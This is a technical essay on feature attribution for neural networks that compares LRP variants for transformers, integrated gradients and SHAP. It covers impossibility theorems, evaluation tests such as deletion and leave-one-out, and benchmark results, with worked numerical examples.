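If two tokens have attention scores of 2 and 0 and values of 4 and 2, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 3.76.

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3.52 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 3.76 |
| AttnLRP | 1.76 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0 | 2.09 |

AttnLRP assigns half of the 3.76, or 1.88, to the attention weights, but only 0.21 of this passes through the softmax to the scores. The constant term of the Taylor expansion absorbs the rest, much as a bias would. Adding 10 to both scores also changes their relevances to 1.26 and −1.05, even though the attention weights and the output stay the same.

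*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* says that the AttnLRP rules conserve relevance locally, but this is true only if the total includes the constant term. Measurements by Nishankar and colleagues agree with the example. In their tests, the softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights constant kept 0.82.

It is less clear which approach produces more useful maps. On ViT-B, a standard image transformer, Nishankar and colleagues found that the softmax rule located objects better, although its conservation error was more than twice as large. By contrast, *Playing the Network Backward* reports that sending ordinary gradients through the whole attention block of a similar model lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. That method differs from AttnLRP, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

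### Relevance for positions

Bakish and colleagues add positions to the list of inputs. If a token vector E and a position vector P add up to z, each coordinate of P receives

R(P) = P · R(z) / (P + E + ε)

which is the ε rule for a sum. Many current language models have no such sum and instead rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the position. For these models, the rule gives the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, separately in each layer.

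They show why this can matter with a tiny attention model that depends only on the order of its tokens, not their content. The existing rules assign zero relevance to every token in this model. On real models the improvement was modest. They tested LLaMA 3 8B on multiple-choice questions and scored each method by how well the tokens it ranked most relevant preserved the prediction. AttnLRP scored 0.365 and their method 0.377. Positional relevance alone scored 0.374, so it evidently carries useful information.

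Three details weaken the results. The method sums only the positive relevances when it combines layers and coordinates, so the final attributions no longer add up to the output, even though the paper presents the method as a way to restore conservation. This summation also seems to matter as much as the positional rules. Without it, the score on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Finally, the full method reduced one error measure on a small LLaMA model by 39%, not the 51% the paper claims, which its table lists for positional relevance alone.

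### Vision transformers with merging layers

Many image transformers merge neighbouring patches in deeper layers or restrict attention to small windows. Nishankar and colleagues point out that AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Their method, HiLRP, sorts every operation into four types, and a new architecture needs no new rule if all its operations belong to these types.

| Operation | Example | Treatment of relevance |
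|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Merging four patches into one | γ rule |
| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Hold one factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Dividing an image into windows | Pass it on unchanged |

If each operation conserves relevance, a chain of them does too. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much relevance reached the pixels of 100 images as a fraction of the logit, which would be 1 if conservation were exact. They also checked how often the pixel with the highest attribution fell on the object.

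| Network | AttnLRP: fraction of logit | AttnLRP: top pixel on object | HiLRP: fraction of logit | HiLRP: top pixel on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

HiLRP clearly improves on totals of zero or three times the logit, but a map that accounts for 13% of the logit does not usefully divide up the prediction. Nishankar and colleagues say that conservation is exact between tokens but only approximate at the pixels, and they attribute the difference to the γ rule in the convolutional layers and the first patch layer. The value of γ also affects more than the map's appearance, since relevance on EfficientViT-B2 grew sharply when γ was zero.

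The AttnLRP columns also show that a map can fail conservation completely and still locate the right object. Nishankar and colleagues caution that the objects in these photographs are easy to locate because they are large and central. In a separate test on a smaller Swin network, HiLRP's rank correlation with sampled Shapley values was 0.53, compared with 0.19 for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM, a simpler heatmap method that does not conserve the output score, reached 0.52.

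### The comparison with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, from October 2025, tests LRP against leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records how much the logit falls. The basic LRP rule gives exactly the same values as leave-one-out in a linear network without biases, but not in the small ReLU network above. There, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ raises it by 2, so leave-one-out gives (3, −2), while the basic rule gives (7, −2). The leave-one-out values add up to 1, not the output score of 5, so no method that conserves the score could match them exactly.

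The first experiment used two attention networks without softmax, trained on small images of digits. They had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in different orders. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, so AttnLRP depends on implementation in trained networks as well as in hand-built examples. Despite its invariance, integrated gradients did not agree with leave-one-out; their correlation was −0.37, while AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero.

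In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT-base to classify short sentences from the SST dataset and longer film reviews from IMDB. They removed tokens by masking them from attention, then averaged the correlation between each method's attributions and the leave-one-out values. They also ran deletion tests, for which the table gives the result of removing the least relevant tokens first minus the result of removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

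| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

(Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.)

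Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers, and changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10 of 12. The researchers conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. The SST result supports this conclusion, but the IMDB result suggests that something else limits the agreement on long texts. The researchers mention that words in long reviews are more strongly correlated.

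Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard, since it can miss words that duplicate each other. On IMDB, both versions of LRP had more than twice the deletion score of leave-one-out, so disagreeing with it may sometimes be a strength. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on SST but worse on IMDB, so the deletion tests don't settle which to choose. The study covers one language model and one way of removing tokens.

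### Cost in backward passes

LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass for each output it explains, however many inputs there are. This also holds for the transformer versions. Bakish and colleagues estimate that their method takes about as much computation as one backward pass. HiLRP needs one backward pass, which also produces a relevance map at every stage of the network. Nishankar and colleagues found HiLRP slower than other single-pass methods, probably because the γ rule requires extra sums with altered weights in each layer, but faster than every multi-pass method in their benchmark. Explaining all 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier would take 1,000 backward passes, because each pass starts from the score of a single class.

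## Do the axioms make an attribution correct?

Integrated gradients provably satisfies its axioms, but people reading an attribution usually want to know something the axioms don't cover. Suppose the method assigns a positive attribution to an applicant's income in a bank's model. The applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score, and the axioms don't guarantee that the attribution answers this.

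Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that for a broad class of models, a user who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess. The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

### Same attribution, different behaviour

Suppose a model f has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness fixes that feature's attribution at f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between or beyond those two points.

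| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Raises the output |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Changes nothing |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Lowers the output |
| max(1 − x, x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Raises the output |
| max(2 − 3x, x) | 2 | 1 | −1 | Raises the output |

The first three functions have the same attribution, but each behaves differently near the input. The first, fourth and fifth are identical for every x above ½, but their attributions are 1, 0 and −1. A network can compute each of the five functions with at most one ReLU.

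Adding more features doesn't help, because if the output is f(x) plus some function of the other features, linearity and the dummy axiom still give x an attribution of f(1) − f(0). Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and the dummy axiom alone determine the attribution of any function that depends on a single feature, so the choice of path makes no difference in this table.

The gradient at x = 1 is correct for all five rows. The second function is a rescaled version of the saturated function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against the gradient. For this function, the gradient of 0 is a wrong measure of what x has contributed since the baseline, but it correctly shows that increasing x further would not raise the output.

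### What the theorem assumes

Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no rule for deciding this from the attribution does better than a coin toss, even if the rule involves chance. A rule's lowest probability of a correct answer across rising models and its lowest across falling models add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

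The proof uses pairs of functions such as x and min(3x, 2 − x). Both have an attribution of 1, so the rule must treat them alike. If it outputs "rises" 70% of the time for an attribution of 1, it is right 70% of the time about the first function and 30% of the time about the second.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline (or part of it, if there are many baselines) lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
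- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

A black baseline meets the first assumption for any pixel that isn't nearly black, and ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second. Linear models don't meet the second, and the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for them, because dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the slope.

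The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead. To examine frequency, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at the input 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of these models if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between ½ and 1. Their proof also requires the baselines to average zero, a condition missing from the statement. With n = 2 and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers, the signs differ for 31% of the models. With 0.8 as the only baseline, they differ for 2%, because a baseline close to the input makes the attribution resemble the slope.

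### Trained networks

Attributions might be more reliable on real networks than on these constructions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples. To find a feature's true effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could be used to identify which direction raised the output and which features the output was sensitive to.

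SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random.

The tabular results are more informative than the image results. If the gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness, also fails on images, then completeness can't be the cause of the failure there. Changing one pixel may have too little effect to predict, and with smaller changes the output sometimes didn't change at all within the computer's precision. Bilodeau and colleagues also used only 20 steps for integrated gradients, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur needed at least 92 to be accurate to within 5% on their CIFAR10 networks. Inaccurate integration may explain part of the method's poor performance, but not SHAP's.

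They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the question is whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five evaluations at random points detect such an effect with 92% probability. This takes far less computation than integrated gradients, but it tests only one feature. Repeating it for all 150,528 inputs of GoogLeNet would take about 750,000 forward passes. Testing joint changes takes even more evaluations per test, roughly 20,000 for ten features together.

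### Is it the wrong question?

One could reply that integrated gradients is meant to compare the input with a baseline, not to describe small changes. All five attributions in the table are correct for that comparison.

I find no fault with this as a defence of the mathematics, but people do use attributions for the other purpose.

 

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, and the proof needs a feature that varies continuously. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion that raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 when added first and lowers it by 0.1 when added second has a Shapley value of zero.

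The defence also fails for some questions about the baseline itself. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for much simpler functions than those the theorem needs, with just one group of correlated features. For example, the product F = x₁x₂ equals 1 at (1, 1), and setting x₁, x₂ or both to zero lowers it by 1 in each case. Separate scores that predicted all three drops would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. A single score for the pair avoids this problem, so *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing to groups of features.

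The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method's result. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

### Closeness to gradient × input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. It ties stable methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy to gradient × input. If such methods are close to the gradient, they should carry information about local behaviour.

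The two theorems are compatible. The bound grows with the model's curvature and is tight only for an almost linear model, but the functions in the table bend sharply. For example, the slope of min(3x, 2 − x) drops from 3 to −1 at x = ½.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks and then shrinking the smoothing width toward zero. Under mild conditions the attributions converge, but the bound is lost because smoothing a drop of 4 in the slope over a width w produces a curvature of about 4/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. They also suggest that the known faults of gradient × input, such as a tendency to trace edges, carry over to all these methods. Without the bound, this is still a conjecture for ReLU networks.

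### Jumps between nearly identical inputs

Two nearly identical inputs can also receive very different attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients need not be Lipschitz in the input, meaning that the change in the attributions can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the input. Their example is F = max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), the distance between two features, with baseline (0, 0).

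| Input | Output | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.001) | 0.001 | −1 | 1.001 |
| (1, 0.999) | 0.001 | 1 | −0.999 |

The output is the same for both inputs and completeness holds for both, but the signs of the attributions reverse from one input to the other. The difference in x₁'s attribution stays at 2 no matter how close the inputs are.

Smooth networks are safer. If the gradient itself is Lipschitz with constant L, feature i's share changes by at most

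M + (range of feature i) · L/2

times the change in the input, where M is the largest size of the partial derivative for that feature. A network that approximates ReLUs very closely has a large L, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

The jump may not be an error. Raising x₁ lowers the output at the first input and raises it at the second, so a method whose attributions changed gradually would have to pass through misleading values in between. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar result, proved by Fokkema and colleagues, that continuous attribution methods can give bad advice near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches. Still, a user whose measurements are accurate only to 0.01 shouldn't trust either row of the table.

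### How the empirical tests can mislead

Since the axioms leave open whether attributions predict behaviour, researchers test it, but each common test has its own weakness.

Deletion and insertion tests give the network images unlike any it was trained on. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every real photograph, and the network computes F = 6x₁ − 5x₂. On real photographs, the output is the shared brightness. At (1, 1), blacking out x₁ changes the output from 1 to −5, while blacking out x₂ changes it from 1 to 6. The deletion test therefore distinguishes this network from one that computes F = x₁, whose output is the same on every real photograph but doesn't change when x₂ is blacked out.

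A variant called ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and retrains the network on the altered images. The network has then been trained on images with missing pixels, but it is a new network, which could learn to use x₂ when x₁ is missing.

Deletion tests usually depend only on the order of the attributions. Attributions of (10, 1, 0) and (6, 3, 0) get the same score, although they sum to 11 and 9 and at most one of them can satisfy completeness. Satisfying completeness can't raise the score on such a test, so the test is a poor way to find out whether completeness is useful.

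In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, in which researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and see whether the attribution map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't be explaining what the network learned. The check found some methods whose maps hardly depended on the network, but maps can also look similar when the attributions are correct. In a linear model with random weights and a black baseline, each pixel's correct attribution is its random weight times its brightness. Black pixels get zero and bright ones usually don't, so the outline of the object remains visible although the model has learned nothing. Passing the check also proves little, because a map of random numbers generated from the weights would pass by changing completely.

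Researchers also disagree about how to compare the two networks. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes relevance takes through the networks as well as the maps, and concludes that the two comparisons detect different kinds of sensitivity to the weights. The issue matters more now that researchers use attributions to correct networks and find circuits, because a method that ignores the weights would undermine those procedures too.

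Tests with bounding boxes check whether the attribution falls on the object. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a correct attribution falls mostly outside the box and scores lower than one that wrongly highlights the ship. An alternative test puts pictures of several classes in a grid and checks whether the attribution for a class falls on its own picture. Attribution to the water then counts as correct because the water is part of the ship picture, but the grid is an unusual input for the network.

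A test with planted ground truth uses a network built by hand or data generated from a rule, so its designer knows which features matter. But hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones, and a network trained on the data may have learned something other than the rule. Even when the function is known exactly, as with min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit differently. Ground truth can therefore show that a method credited an irrelevant feature, but often not how much credit a relevant one deserves.

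### Do more axioms bring better scores?

*DeepFaith* (2025) compares attribution methods on ten measures of faithfulness. The table gives average ranks (lower is better) for three combinations of dataset and network, two of which use OCT scans, a type of medical image. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several baselines.

| Method | First combination | Second combination | Third combination | Mean |
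|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 7.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 5.8 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 6.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| LRP | 12.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

A different method ranks first in each combination. LRP moves from last of the four in the first combination to first in the second. Integrated gradients satisfies the most axioms of the four, but its mean rank is only slightly better than DeepLIFT's and LRP's, and slightly worse than DeepLIFT SHAP's. Averaging ranks also treats ten different measures as equally important, so small differences in the last column mean little.

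*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps only attributions that remain stable under random noise added to the image. On ResNet-18, removing the top pixels chosen by LRP or RISE caused the steepest initial fall in the network's confidence. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. LRP and RISE also did best on the grid test, though neither satisfies all the axioms of integrated gradients. For attributions to the final layer, most methods changed the prediction at the first deletion step, including some that located the object poorly, so a good deletion score doesn't guarantee good localisation.

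The earlier comparisons don't show a pattern either. Integrated gradients did better than DeepLIFT on four sets of texts, but on BERT it did worse than LRP, both in deletion tests and in agreement with leave-one-out. On a vision transformer, the best localisation came from a variant of LRP in *Playing the Network Backward*, whose developers had selected its settings by localisation score.

Methods that satisfy more axioms have not consistently scored better on these tests. This is evidence against the claim that the axioms guarantee faithfulness, but only weak evidence that they are useless, because most of the tests do not use the sum of the attributions and none checks whether equivalent networks get the same attributions.

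### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Perhaps the most direct test is to change a feature and check whether the effect matches its attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies this test to 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features. The researchers changed each feature inside the language model, a method they call steering.

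| Attribution | Rank correlation with size of effect | Rank correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and integrated gradients, linear model | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | Not significant |
| Integrated gradients, small neural network | 0.278 | Not significant |

The attributions were modestly informative about which features mattered, but they did not reliably show whether a feature would raise or lower the output. A rank correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranks. In the linear case, the model's plain weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410.

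SHAP and integrated gradients share a row because they give the same attributions for a linear model, where both multiply the weight by the feature's difference from its baseline value. If a feature is below its baseline value, the attribution has the opposite sign to the weight. This may be why the weights predicted direction better, and it is the same mismatch between contribution and slope as in the five functions. The steering also changed the language model, whereas the attributions describe a smaller model that takes the language model's features as input, so differences between the two models may have lowered the correlations.

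Lundstrom and colleagues had more success with units inside image networks. They ranked the units of one convolutional layer of ResNet-152 by conductance and set them to zero one group at a time. Accuracy fell rapidly when they started with the highest-ranked units, and when they started with the lowest-ranked, it stayed higher than with a random order. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

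They also tried a photograph of two traffic lights, in which integrated gradients had highlighted the one on the right. They set to zero the 1% of units most responsible for that part of the attribution map. The attributions moved to the light on the left, and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the 1% of units with the highest overall conductance instead scattered the attributions and lowered the confidence to 0.939. The targeted removal worked less well on a photograph of a fireboat, where some of the attribution stayed in place. The attributions may have predicted the effect of setting units to zero because this is a large change towards an inactive state, which is much closer to the comparison with a baseline than a small change around the input would be.

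### What the axioms are good for

Sarpong and Commey argue that axioms are valuable because they are theorems about the method, and so hold for every dataset and architecture. Benchmark results can change from one dataset or architecture to another, as LRP's ranks in *DeepFaith* show. If a complete and implementation-invariant method gives a strange result, the user can rule out missing attribution and the way the network was coded, so the cause must lie in the network, the data, the baseline or the numerical integration.

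They also report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They think that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This holds for min(x₁, x₂), where both divisions are defensible, but not when a user wants to know whether raising x would raise the output. That question has a correct answer, and an attribution can suggest the wrong one.

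Completeness is most useful for accounting. Suppose an insurer's model sets a premium of $900 for a customer and $500 for the baseline customer, and the attributions are $250 for age, $200 for the car and −$50 for the address. They add up to the $400 difference, so the insurer knows that nothing is missing or counted twice. It can add up the attributions for related features, or average them over thousands of customers, and the totals will still match the differences in premium. But the customer wouldn't necessarily save $200 by switching to a cheaper car, since the effect of the car may depend on the driver's age. The insurer can find the saving by running the model again with the other car.
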